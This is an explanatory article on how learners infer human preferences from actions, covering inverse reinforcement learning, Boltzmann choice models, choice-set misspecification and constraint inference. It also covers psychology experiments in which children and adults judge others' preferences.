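# Inferring preferences from freely chosen and passively observed human actions

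## How a learner infers preferences from actions

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they do. Economists have inferred preferences from purchases and journeys since the 1970s. Computer scientists began working on the problem in the late 1990s and called it inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In IRL, a program called the learner takes a record of someone's behaviour and returns a reward function, which scores outcomes or actions numerically to represent what the person wants. Engineers use IRL and related methods to recommend driving routes, teach robots household tasks and train chatbots. How much the learner can infer from a recorded action depends on how the action came about.

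If a person takes an apple from a full bowl that also holds pears and plums, and nobody is looking, this is decent evidence that they preferred an apple to a pear or a plum at that moment. A single act can't show how strong the preference was or whether it will last until tomorrow. If the apple was the last fruit in the bowl, taking it shows at most that the person preferred an apple to nothing, and someone who loves pears might have done the same.

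Or suppose a friend is watching to find out what fruit to buy, and the person picks the apple to let the friend know. This choice may be better evidence of the person's general taste than the unobserved one, because the person meant it to be understood, but worse evidence of what they felt like eating that afternoon. Finally, suppose a machine offers an apple and a pear, and the person takes the apple. This is evidence that they preferred the apple to the pear, but not of how much they like plums, and it hardly shows that they wanted fruit at all. The log entry could be "took an apple" in all four cases.

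### States, actions and rewards

IRL takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (what is in the bowl, where the person is standing), a set of actions for each state, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R that assigns a number to states or to actions in states. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

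Immediate reward explains little of what people do over time. Walking to the kitchen, for example, brings no reward in itself. The theory therefore scores an action by its value, Q*(s, a), which is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s plus the discounted reward the person can expect later if they act optimally from then on.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a good policy, while IRL starts with observed behaviour and searches for the reward function behind it. In Stuart Russell's 1998 statement of the problem, quoted in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007), the learner has measurements of an agent's behaviour over time, measurements of what the agent could sense, and a model of the environment, and must determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement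 learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presented three algorithms for doing this, two for a learner that knows the person's whole policy and one for the more realistic case of a learner that has only a finite set of recorded trajectories. Ng and Russell assumed that the behaviour was optimal. They also pointed out that many different reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, a difficulty they called degeneracy, which has occupied the field ever since. In the extreme case, a reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the observed one. To deal with this, they used a heuristic that favours reward functions under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin.

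Ramachandran and Amir argue for learning a reward function rather than just copying the policy, because a reward function is more compact and carries over to new circumstances. If the bowl moves to a high shelf, a program that has only copied how someone reached for it can't predict what they will do, but one that has inferred how much the person values an apple and dislikes climbing can work out whether they would fetch a chair. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from economics. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world and has seldom changed the rate, so the historical data hardly show how Danes react to a lower one. A team of economists estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and computed what people with those preferences would do under other rates. They found that a lower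 tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

Learning a person's reward function is different from adopting it. A robot that watches someone in the morning can infer that the person wants coffee, but *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that the robot should not want coffee itself. Its goal should be to serve the person's reward function, which it can only infer from evidence.

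### The noisy-choice model and Bayes' rule

People do not always take the option they like better. A learner that assumed they did would get into trouble the first time a lover of apples took a pear, because the only reward function consistent with both choices rates the two fruits exactly equal. Most methods therefore assume that people take better options more often, without always doing so. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the assumption in a general form. Let C be the choice set, the options that the person could have taken and actually considered, and let r(c) be the reward of option c. The person picks c with probability

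P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 all options are equally likely, and as β grows the best option becomes nearly certain. Where an action has later consequences, its value Q* takes the place of r. The papers call this Boltzmann rationality, and some, such as Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) in *Showing versus Doing*, write it with a temperature that equals 1/β. Only differences in reward matter. With two options, the person takes the better one with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)), where the gap is the difference in reward between them.

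The formula's exponential form has at least two derivations, which make different assumptions about the person. In the economists' version, which Rawat and Rust trace to Daniel McFadden's work of 1973, people always take the option that is best for them, but an outside observer can't see everything that makes it best (this apple has a bruise, that person had a pear at lunch). If the hidden factors follow a Gumbel distribution, the observed choices match the formula exactly. Jeon and colleagues instead derive it from a person who settles for options that are good enough on average. Among all the patterns of choice that fall short of the best by a given average amount, the formula describes the one that requires the fewest further assumptions.

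The two derivations fit the data equally well but explain the occasional choice of a pear differently. In the economists' derivation, the person wanted the pear. In the other, the person made a mistake or did not care enough to look. The difference matters in practice because a machine meant to help this person should hand over the pear in the first case and might reasonably offer an apple in the second. No record of choices of this kind can show which explanation is correct.

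Given a model of choice, a learner can reason backwards with Bayes' rule, which states how evidence should change a belief:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r, C) × P(r).

Here P(r) is the prior, the probability that the learner gave to the reward function r before the action, and the sign ∝ means "proportional to". Suppose the learner considers two hypotheses: the person likes apples better than pears, or likes pears better than apples by the same margin, where β times the margin is 2. The person is free to take either fruit and takes the apple. Under the apple hypothesis, the probability of this choice was 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 0.88, compared with 0.12 under the pear hypothesis. If the learner started at even odds, the odds are now e², or about 7.4, to 1 in favour of the apple hypothesis, which is a probability of 88 per cent.

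It is worth changing the numbers to see what drives the result. A second free apple multiplies the odds by 7.4 again, to about 55 to 1, as long as the two choices are independent, while a pear on the second occasion brings them back to even. A learner that began at 10 to 1 in favour of pears would, after one apple, still lean slightly towards pears. If the person chooses carelessly, so that β times the gap is only 0.5, one apple moves even odds to no more than about 1.6 to 1. (The learner sees only the product of β and the gap, so a careless person with a strong preference looks just like a careful person with a mild one.)

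If the apple was the only fruit in the bowl, the choice set has one member, so both hypotheses give the act a probability of 1 and the odds don't change. A learner that mistakenly believed there was also a pear in the bowl would still arrive at odds of 7.4 to 1, even though the act provides no evidence about preference.

### How the main methods differ

Bayesian, maximum-entropy and comparison-based methods all use some version of the noisy-choice formula. They differ in what they treat as an option and in the form of their output.

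Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method returns a probability distribution over reward functions because a typical record of actions holds too little information to identify a single one. In their example, one action leads at random to any of three states, so a person who keeps taking it might be trying to reach any of the three. The method uses each recorded action's value Q*, as above, to assign the action a probability, then multiplies these probabilities across the record. Since calculating the distribution exactly takes too much computation, a program moves randomly through the space of reward functions, spending more time near the probable ones.

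The method assumes that the person is trying to maximise reward and that their policy does not change over time. Someone trying out fruits to discover which they like violates the first assumption, and someone who is tired of apples after a week of them violates the second. The inferred rewards also depend on the prior. Ramachandran and Amir show that their model, with a prior under which most rewards are likely to be close to zero, gives the same answer as Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm if the learner knows the whole policy, the policy is optimal, and one keeps only the single most probable reward function.

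*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) treats whole paths as the options. A path's reward is a weighted sum of its features, such as miles of motorway or number of hard left turns, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that reward. The learner looks for weights under which the expected features match those in the record, without assuming anything beyond that match.

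Ziebart and colleagues' model can give different results from a model that scores one action at a time. For example, if three equally good routes lead from A to B and two of them share their first stretch of road, Ziebart and colleagues' model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-by-action model splits its probability equally at each fork, so the separate route gets 50 per cent and the other two get 25 per cent each. It can therefore give a route a higher probability merely because that route has fewer forks.

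They tested both models on more than 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. On trips held back from training, the maximum-entropy model's most likely route overlapped with the driver's actual route for 78.8 per cent of the distance, compared with 77.3 per cent for the action-by-action model. The improvement is statistically significant but small, which suggests that the choice between these two models makes little difference for predicting routes. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described a later variant of the maximum-entropy approach as the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

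Comparison-based methods dispense with demonstrations. The person sees two pieces of behaviour, for instance two recordings of a robot or two answers from a chatbot, and says which is better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the standard model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(2) − R(1))).

This is the noisy-choice formula with two options and β absorbed into the scale of the rewards. Developers fit a reward function that makes the recorded judgements as probable as possible, then train the robot or chatbot to score well on it.

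Jeon and colleagues treat both comparisons and demonstrations as choices from a set of options. The learner displays the options in a comparison, but in a demonstration they are implicit and include every other path the person could have taken. A demonstration is therefore more informative, because it rules out more reward functions, but also riskier, because the learner has to guess what the alternatives were. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that must cross a room with a rug in it. If both paths in a comparison end at the goal, the person's answer can reveal that they mind the rug, but nothing about the goal. A demonstration that ends at the goal, when it could have ended elsewhere, reveals both.

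Each of these methods needs a model of how the person chooses, and none can infer that model from the recorded actions alone. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, observe that learning from demonstrations, comparisons and physical corrections all assume that people behave near-optimally. Researchers turned to these methods because specifying the right objective for a machine is hard. Milli and Dragan warn that the methods may replace this problem with that of correctly describing human behaviour, which may be no easier.

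### Three questions behind "self-chosen" and "observed"

The contrast between freely chosen and passively observed actions has no single standard technical meaning, and the two categories overlap, since a person can choose freely while someone watches. The terms also vary in meaning between papers. Ziebart and colleagues use "passive observation" to describe a learner watching a driver. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the passive observer is the human, who watches the machine's behaviour and judges it, so "observed" is the label for critiques and comparisons. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) complain that the field lacks a common classification, and propose one with nine dimensions after surveying 141 papers. Three questions matter most for inferring preferences, and each concerns a different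 part of the calculation.

The choice set C depends on which alternatives the person had. In a free choice, the person had at least two options that were available, noticed and affordable. In a constrained choice, the alternatives were missing, unnoticed, forbidden or too costly. In the extreme case there is only one option, such as the last apple in a bowl.

Whether the person acted with the learner in mind determines what the person was trying to achieve, and so what belongs in the exponent of the formula. A literal demonstrator just does the task. A teaching demonstrator, called pedagogic in the papers, picks actions that will inform the learner. People may also act strategically, to change what the learner will do later. When Ho and colleagues told some participants that a partner would learn from their moves on a grid, those participants took different paths from people who were only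 playing for points. Milli and Dragan stress that a learner may not know which kind of person it is learning from.

Who selected the situation? The noisy-choice formula takes the options as given, but the options came from somewhere. Written out in full, the probability of the record is

P(C, c | r) = P(C | r) × P(c | r, C).

The last factor is the familiar formula. P(C | r) is the probability that a person with reward function r ends up in front of these options. If the learner presents a query, a set of options it has chosen to see what the person picks, this probability is the same for every r and drops out of Bayes' rule. If people find their own way to the options, it may depend on r. Someone who crosses the market to a stall that sells only apples reveals a good deal by walking there, although choosing apples at the stall is uninformative because there is no other option. Metz and colleagues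 make a related point about chatbots. A user who volunteers a thumbs-up has picked that answer out of many that they left without comment, so a learner should not weigh it like a rating that the user gave on request.

Passive observation here means that the learner records behaviour without selecting the situation, and that the person is not acting for the learner's benefit. This definition answers two of these questions but not whether the person had alternatives. The table applies all three questions to some common sources of data.

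| Record | Were there alternatives? | Did the person act with the learner in mind? | Who selected the situation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic recordings | Usually several routes, but the learner must guess which ones the driver considered | Usually not | The driver, an employer or a passenger |
| Staged demonstrations | Yes, within the limits of the task | Often; the person may be teaching | The researcher who set the task |
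| Clicks on a website | Only the items on the screen, and of those only the ones the user noticed | Usually not, though some users click to steer later recommendations | The user opened the page; the site picked the items |
| Pairwise ratings of chatbot answers | Two answers, both in view | Yes; the rater is there to supply a judgement | The developer or the learning program |

Traffic recordings come closest to passive observation, but the drivers did not choose everything. Passengers presumably named most of the destinations in the Pittsburgh taxi data. This does not harm Ziebart and colleagues' work, because their method takes each trip's destination as given and learns only what drivers like and dislike in a road. Using the same data to infer where taxi drivers like to go would be a serious mistake.

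With pairwise ratings, the learner knows the choice set exactly, but the rater cannot ask for a third answer. A rater who dislikes both must still pick one unless the interface allows another response. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers commonly let raters declare a tie, which counts as an even split, or call the pair incomparable, which removes it from the data. Neither option records that both answers were bad. Because only differences in reward enter the formula, preferring the less bad of two poor answers counts exactly as much as preferring the better of two good ones.

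## What an action reveals when the alternatives are limited

A person who has to eat and finds only an apple in the bowl will take it with probability 1 whichever fruit they prefer, so the action doesn't change the learner's odds about their preference. This differs from a rater who has to choose between two bad answers, because the rater still has two options.

Repeating a forced choice adds no evidence, because 1 multiplied by itself is still 1. But repetition misleads a learner that wrongly assumes the bowl also contains a pear. In the earlier example, each apple multiplied the odds in favour of the apple hypothesis by e², or about 7.4. Five forced apples multiply them by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A learner that started at 1,000 to 1 in favour of pears would finish at 22 to 1 in favour of apples, without having received any evidence. The record would also seem plausible to the learner, because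 someone who really preferred apples by the margin in that example would take five in a row about half the time.

### Choice sets and grounding functions

To use the formula, a learner needs a list of options and a way to score each of them. This is easy when the options are fruit, but harder when a person shouts at a robot, pushes its arm or switches it off, because a reward function that scores robot behaviour has no score for a shout. Jeon and colleagues therefore add a grounding function, ψ, which translates each option into the robot behaviour it stands for. The person then picks option c with probability proportional to exp(β · r(ψ(c))). If an option could lead to several behaviours, the formula uses their average reward.

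The options in a comparison or a demonstration are already behaviour, so ψ leaves them as they are. When a person can switch a robot off, the options are pressing the button and doing nothing, which ψ has to translate into robot behaviour. Jeon and colleagues translate pressing the button into the path the robot had taken up to that moment, then standing still until time runs out. Doing nothing becomes the path the robot was about to follow. A press is thus a comparison between stopping and carrying on, and the learner can infer that whatever the robot was about to do probably had a low reward. If the person never errs (β grows without limit), the learner can discard every reward function that scores carrying on above stopping.

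When a person could stop a robot but doesn't, their inaction is weak evidence that they approve of what it is doing. This inference is reasonable if the person is watching with a hand near the stop button. If they have fallen asleep, they aren't choosing to let the robot continue, and a robot that treats their silence as approval will grow steadily more confident without any real evidence.

### When the learner has the wrong list

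*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when the learner's list of options differs from the person's. In its opening example, a shop stocks an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy wrapping and a cheap, dull-looking pack with more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs concludes that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

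A robot can sometimes tell that its list of the person's options is wrong, because the person does something the robot thought impossible. Freedman and colleagues suggest that the robot should then fall back on a safe default. They concentrate on errors the robot can't detect this way, and sort them by how the robot's list relates to the person's and by whether the person had access to the best option from the two lists combined, as ranked by the person's true reward function.

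| Class | Robot's list compared with the person's | Did the person have the best option? | Robot's confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Too short | Yes | Usually too high | 0.04 |
| A2 | Too long | Yes | Usually too low | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some options missing, others added | Yes | Usually too high | −0.001 |
| B2 | Too long | No | Usually too low | 0.228 |
| B3 | Some options missing, others added | No | No clear tendency | 2.059 |

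There is no class B1, because a list that is merely too short can't contain a best option that the person lacked.

The figures come from simulations on four grids of 20 by 20 squares. A robot starts in the top left corner, the goal is in the bottom right, and some squares contain lava in varying amounts. The true reward is a weighted sum of the lava touched, reaching the goal and a penalty for every step. The robot is given the weight for reaching the goal and must infer the other two. For each class and each grid, Freedman and colleagues drew six random pairs of lists from a pool of paths. Every path in the pool would be best under some reward function. The simulated person demonstrated the best path on their own list. The robot then updated its beliefs twice, once using the person's real list and once using the wrong one.

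Freedman and colleagues compared the two resulting beliefs by entropy and regret. Entropy measures how spread out a belief is. They subtracted the entropy of the mistaken belief from that of the correctly inferred one, so a positive difference means that the error made the robot overconfident. Regret is the true reward the robot earns by acting on the correctly inferred belief, minus what it earns by acting on the mistaken one. Regret can be negative, because an error sometimes happens to move the robot's belief closer to the truth. The median regret was zero in every class, which suggests that many of the errors did not change what the robot did.

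Lists that were too long tended to make the robot less confident, while the imaginary pear did the opposite, because the effect depends on which options the learner adds. Suppose an apple and a pear are on offer, and the learner imagines a third fruit, a finer apple that an apple lover would value twice as much as the ordinary one. (In units of β times value, the apple lover gives 2 to the ordinary apple, 4 to the finer one and 0 to the pear, while the pear lover gives 2 to the pear and 0 to both apples.) If the person takes the ordinary apple, the choice now seems strange for an apple lover, and the odds that the person prefers apples are about 1.1 to 1 instead of 7.4 to 1.

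Freedman and colleagues also proved that some errors cancel on average. When the robot's list of options is too short, swapping it with the person's list makes the robot's list too long by the same options. If the person would demonstrate the same path from either list, the swap also exchanges the correct belief and the mistaken one, so the regret stays the same size but changes sign. The figures for A1 and A2 mirror each other in this way because the person has the best option in both cases and demonstrates it. If every pair of lists is as likely to occur as its swapped version, the expected regret is zero. This gives little reassurance to anyone building a particular robot, because a robot that overlooks the same shelf every day never encounters the swapped cases that would offset its regret.

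Since random lists are not very realistic, Freedman and colleagues built a fifth grid around a plausible human habit. People tend to think of a goal as the place where you stop, so the simulated person considered only paths that ended there. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several, and its list included one more path, which avoided the lava but ended somewhere else. The person never thought of that path and demonstrated a long one that ran through some lava. The robot took this as a deliberate rejection of the lava-free path. That one extra path left the robot with a belief that was both badly wrong and too spread out (the entropy change was −0.614), and acting on it led to a regret of 0.666.

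Class B3 did by far the most harm. Its largest single regret was 24.7, compared with 1.6 in B2 and 1.2 in A3. Only in B3 can the person's choice be the worst item on the robot's list. In one example, the person has two bad paths and demonstrates the one that touches slightly less lava. The robot's list omits the rejected path but includes several that are shorter and touch less lava than the chosen one. The robot therefore infers that the person picked the longest path with the most lava because they enjoy both, which moves its belief directly away from the truth. If its list had included the rejected path, the robot would have learned that the person dislikes lava, though it would still have inferred that they like long paths.

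Freedman and colleagues suggest that a designer who is unsure which options the human had should list too many rather than too few. The average benefit in class A2 is tiny compared with its standard deviation of 0.49, so the main reason to follow this advice is that it makes B3 less likely. The advice also carries a risk, since the peanut robot and the robot in the fifth grid both went wrong by assuming too many options.

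### Inferring the options as well

The obvious remedy is to infer what the person could have done along with what they wanted. Economists and marketing researchers have worked on this for decades, and they call the options that a buyer or traveller actually weighs up the "consideration set". Guevara (2026), in *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set*, reviews the ways of finding it. Asking people is expensive, and they misremember. Treating the set as unknown means allowing for every possible subset of the options, and just 20 options have over a million subsets. Methods that assume only a minimum size for the set generally yield a range of possible preferences instead of a single estimate.

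Guevara studies the shortcut of treating everything the person has chosen in the past, together with the present choice, as the set of options. Transit smart cards, for example, record which routes each passenger has used. Every option on such a list was certainly available and noticed at some point, but the list is biased towards the person's favourites, which are more likely to get onto it. Guevara proves that this bias disappears in the long run if people follow the noisy-choice formula and their options and tastes stay the same. Each option's correction is the number of times the person chose it divided by the probability of choosing it, and over a long record this ratio comes out the same for every option and cancels. In his simulations about five past choices seemed to be enough, although the method failed when the options' attributes changed from one occasion to the next. The method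 also provides no information about the tastes of the most loyal customers. If someone has taken an apple every day, the apple is the only item on the list, so the formula gives it a probability of 1 however much or little the person likes apples.

Even a learner that knows every consideration set can compare only some of the options. According to *Quantile restrictions, revealed rankings, and the limits of multinomial choice* (2026), two options can be compared only if they appear in the same set or are linked by a chain of overlapping sets. If some people choose only between apples and pears, and everyone else only between plums and cherries, the learner can't tell from their choices whether people prefer apples to plums. Adding some people who choose between apples and plums would be enough to link all four.

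*Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (2026) notes that economists have typically had to restrict preferences, consideration or the variation in their data to distinguish what people want from what they notice. It examines whether one can calculate effects on consumers' welfare without separating the two. That might be enough for assessing a tax. But a robot that helps with shopping needs to know whether the customer disliked the cheaper peanuts or missed them, because it should point them out only if the customer missed them.

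Roboticists often take the reward function as known and infer what was off limits, which *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) defines as inverse constraint learning. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, do this by looking for higher-reward paths that an expert did not take. Their program first learns from the expert's recorded movements how the machine responds to commands. It then makes small random changes to the commands, predicts where each variation would have led, and keeps those that would have produced more reward than the expert's commands, including an estimate of later reward. If the expert was doing as well as the constraint allowed, every one of these variations must break the constraint somewhere. The program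 trains a neural network to mark them as forbidden, so nobody has to collect examples of a robot breaking the constraint.

In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the inferred and true forbidden regions (the area they share divided by the area they cover together). The overlap averaged 0.71 for their method and 0.43 for the better of two earlier methods, although both earlier methods also had recordings that might break the rules. On five simulated robots, their method led to 35 to 97 per cent fewer violations than that better earlier method.

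These results depend on the learner having the right reward function. If the expert avoids a shortcut because they dislike it, and the reward function leaves that dislike out, the program will wrongly mark the shortcut as forbidden. The peanut robot made the opposite error when it treated a missing option as a rejected one.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for inferring preferences and constraints together, which relies on people with different preferences facing the same constraints. In its simulated grid, one walker prefers grass and another prefers rock, but both walk to the same goal and neither ever enters the water. The method sorts 20 unlabelled paths into two groups, estimates each group's preferences, and marks an unvisited square as forbidden if this makes the recorded paths sufficiently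 more probable. On a small grid, its mean squared error in recovering the constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume everyone has the same preferences.

The program also marked some dry, passable squares as forbidden only because neither walker had a reason to go there. The improvement does not seem to come from telling the two walkers apart. In a separate test, Shah and colleagues ran the program with only one type of walker allowed, and the error was 0.027, compared with 0.023 with two. That difference is far smaller than the variation between runs. Both simulated walkers disliked water and were also unable to enter it, so the record could hardly show whether dislike or inability kept them out.

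*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a general result behind these difficulties, which Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018. If a learner infers a person's reward function and their way of choosing together from a single stream of behaviour, and favours the simplest joint explanation, some of the explanations open to it will always be degenerate and miss the person's real preferences. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) concludes that a method must either assume how people choose or learn it from data. The options a person had in mind are part of how they chose, so the learner needs another source for them, such as a picture of the shelf, a price list or an answer from the shopper.

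### Costs, threats and mistaken beliefs

Even a learner with a picture of the shelf has to decide what counts as an option. A free choice requires at least two affordable options, and "affordable" seems to need a cut-off. Suppose the apple is free and the pear costs money. The learner can keep the pear on the list and subtract the cost from its reward. With the same preferences as before and a cost of 10, in units of β times value, practically everyone takes the apple. Seeing someone do so moves even odds that they prefer apples to only 1.0003 to 1, almost the same as if there were no pear. With a cost of 2, which exactly cancels a pear lover's preference, the odds come to about 2 to 1. There is therefore no sharp boundary between constrained and free choice, and where one draws the line matters less than whether the learner has the right cost. A learner that treated the pear as free would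 still arrive at 7.4 to 1. The learner also needs the cost to this particular person, since a price that is trivial for one shopper may be out of the question for another.

Threats limit a person's options in the same way. When someone hands over their wallet at gunpoint, the choice is constrained, but it is still strong evidence that they would rather lose the wallet than be shot. It can't show what they would do with their money if there were no gun, which is normally what a learner is meant to infer. A learner that observes the handover but not the gun will wrongly infer that the victim is generous.

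If the person never noticed the pear, the learner should leave it off the list of alternatives, but if they noticed it and thought it was made of wax, the learner has to include it and score it as a wax pear. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) tests a correction for mistaken beliefs like the latter. Two simulated people compare unfinished routes for a robot that has to reach a goal. One believes that the robot can pass through walls and the other does not, so a route that stops at a wall just short of the goal may look almost complete to the first and hopeless to the second. Both want only that the robot reaches the goal. The learner assumes that each person judges a route by its reward so far plus whatever that person expects to follow after it stops. On this assumption, it recovered the same reward function from both sets of choices.

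### Manners

Social rules are a harder case because the forbidden option may be visible, available and free. Ridout (2020), in *A Model of Justification*, discusses a 1979 experiment in which people chose between two rooms showing films, one empty and one with a person in a wheelchair. Participants typically chose the empty room when the two rooms showed different films, but not when they showed the same film. According to Ridout, they would rather sit alone but need an excuse, such as a difference between the films.

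Ridout's model gives a person one true preference and a set of rankings that they think a good and reasonable person might hold. The person considers only the options that at least one of these respectable rankings puts first, and chooses the one they truly like best. For example, someone might most want to watch film 1 alone, then film 2 alone, and least of all film 1 with a stranger. Choosing between the two films alone, they take film 1. Choosing between film 1 alone and film 1 with the stranger, they join the stranger, because no respectable ranking puts watching the same film alone first. Choosing between film 1 with the stranger and film 2 alone, they take film 2. These choices form a cycle, so no reward function for the three options can rank every chosen option above the rejected one. The noisy-choice model can explain the cycle only as carelessness or near-indifference, though the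 person was neither careless nor indifferent.

Such circles are useful to a learner that expects them. Ridout proves that if the learner knows the person's true preference, perhaps from anonymous choices, the person's other choices reveal which justifications they accept. If the learner knows neither the preference nor the justifications, the choices still narrow down both. But the learner has to see the person choose from several different sets of options. If it saw only the choice between two rooms with the same film, it would conclude that the person liked company. Ridout also points out that people who choose several times in quick succession will probably try to keep their excuses consistent.

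The economist Amartya Sen questioned whether even a perfectly free choice shows what someone would like to have. *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen, 1997) describes a garden party guest who would be delighted if the host led them to the most comfortable chair, but who won't rush to take it and sits somewhere less comfortable. Good manners also lead a guest who would happily take an apple from a bowl of two to take nothing when there is only one.

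The apple example violates an assumption of the noisy-choice model, that the odds of taking a particular apple over taking nothing depend only on the rewards of those two options. Under the model, a second apple in the bowl can't change these odds, but it reverses them for the polite guest. The chair example is more troublesome in practice. Both chairs were available, noticed and free of charge, so the guest's choice meets every criterion for a free choice, and the learner concludes that the guest prefers the worse chair. A helpful robot would then lead the guest to that chair at the next party. When the host leads the guest to the comfortable chair, the choice set has only one option, so the formula reveals nothing about the guest's preferences, even though the guest gets the chair they want.

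One reply is that the learner has described the options too crudely. Taking the last apple in front of other people is a different outcome from taking one of two, and grabbing the best chair is different from accepting it. If the learner scores these outcomes separately, the guest's choices are consistent with liking comfort and disliking looking greedy. Sen allows for this, arguing that the guest may well be maximising something, as long as what they rank includes how the choice is made and who makes it.

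But if the description of an outcome may include the whole set from which the person chose it, no option ever appears in two different sets, so no pattern of choices can be inconsistent, not even the circle of film choices. A learner that allows this can explain any record but can't predict the next choice, because what someone took from one bowl has no bearing on what they would take from another. To avoid this, the learner must settle in advance which details count, for instance that an apple is the last one but not that it is Tuesday. Varying those details can show whether they affect what people do, but the learner still needs some knowledge of manners to choose which details to test.

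Sen also observed that people often have to choose before they have made up their minds, a problem that richer descriptions do not solve. Someone who can't decide between an apple and a pear may grab one as the host carries the bowl away, and the log will record this like any other choice. Over many such occasions they might take each fruit half the time, and under the noisy-choice model we would infer that they like both equally. The host could test this by slightly improving one of the fruits, say by adding a spoonful of cream to the pear. Someone who liked both equally, and likes cream, would now take the pear, while someone who was undecided might be no closer to a decision.

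## How people judge preferences from free and forced choices

When people buy a present or cook for a guest, they have to infer what the other person likes, often from a few choices they have seen that person make. Psychologists have tested whether people consider what else the person could have chosen, with mixed results. Very young children can do this when the options are in plain view, but older children and adults often treat an action as a sign of what someone wants even when they know the person had little choice.

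### A squirrel and a box of toys

Kushnir, Xu and Wellman (2010), in *Young Children Use Statistical Sampling to Infer the Preferences of Other People*, showed three- and four-year-olds a squirrel puppet that took five red discs out of a box. Discs made up all of the toys in the box for a third of the children, half for another third, and 18 per cent for the rest, and the other toys were blue flowers. The experimenter then laid out a disc, a flower and a yellow cylinder, and asked the child for the one that Squirrel liked. Each child did this twice, with different toys the second time. On average, children picked the kind that Squirrel had taken 0.96 times out of 2 when the box held nothing else, 1.29 times when that kind made up half the box, and 1.67 times when it made up 18 per cent. Picking at random would give an average of 0.67.

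Squirrel did the same thing in all three cases, so the difference must come from what he left in the box. The Association for Psychological Science's *Preschoolers Use Statistics to Understand Others* describes a similar result with toddlers aged 18 to 24 months, who watched an adult take five toys of one kind from a box. The adult played happily with the toys whether that kind made up 18 or 82 per cent of the box, but the toddlers inferred a preference only when it made up 18 per cent.

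*The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) explains the preschoolers' answers with a model that economists use to predict which cars and refrigerators people will buy. It adds two assumptions to the noisy-choice model. An option's value is the sum of the values of its features, and the learner's prior for each of those values is a bell curve centred on zero. Rarity matters because every toy in the box counts as an option. Suppose the learner considers only two hypotheses, that Squirrel is indifferent or that he likes discs better than flowers, with β times the margin equal to 2. Five discs from the half-and-half box favour the second hypothesis by about 17 to 1. Five from the box with few discs favour it by about 480 to 1, because an indifferent squirrel would take five discs in a row from that box only about once in 5,300 tries. If the box holds only discs, taking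 five doesn't change the odds.

The model's predictions matched the children's answers closely, except that children who saw the box of discs picked the disc somewhat more often than predicted. The excess was not statistically significant and may be chance, but Lucas and colleagues suggest it may have arisen because Squirrel didn't have to take anything. If he could have left with nothing, taking a disc shows that he preferred it to nothing. Adding one unseen option to the model improved the fit. It also led to the prediction that the children's leaning towards the disc should disappear if they know the puppet has to take something.

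Children also seem to grasp how strong a preference is. In another experiment that Lucas and colleagues describe, 31 preschoolers saw a puppet choose toy A over toy C five times out of five, and toy B over toy C seven times out of ten. The children never saw the puppet choose between A and B, and it had taken B more often, but 86 per cent concluded that it liked A better. They compared A and B through C, and went by how consistently the puppet chose each toy rather than how many times.

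### Sweets and electric shocks

Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, tested 85 adult students on a much larger set of choices. Each of 47 cards showed which option somebody had taken and which they had passed up. About half the students saw choices between bags of sweets, and sorted the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked one particular sweet, X. The top card showed someone taking a single X instead of a bag of four other sweets. A card on which someone took X and three other sweets instead of a single sweet ranked much lower, since almost anybody would do that.

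Social psychologists had usually explained such judgements by listing features that make a choice revealing. Correspondent inference theory, which Jones and Davis published in 1965, includes the rule that a choice is stronger evidence of a preference for X if no rejected option contained X. Jern and colleagues object that nobody has supplied a complete list of rules, or a way to decide between two rules that conflict. Their own approach, inverse decision-making, instead adds up the values of the sweets in each bag, puts the totals into the noisy-choice formula and applies Bayes' rule. The resulting order had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the students' average order, where 1 would mean the two were identical.

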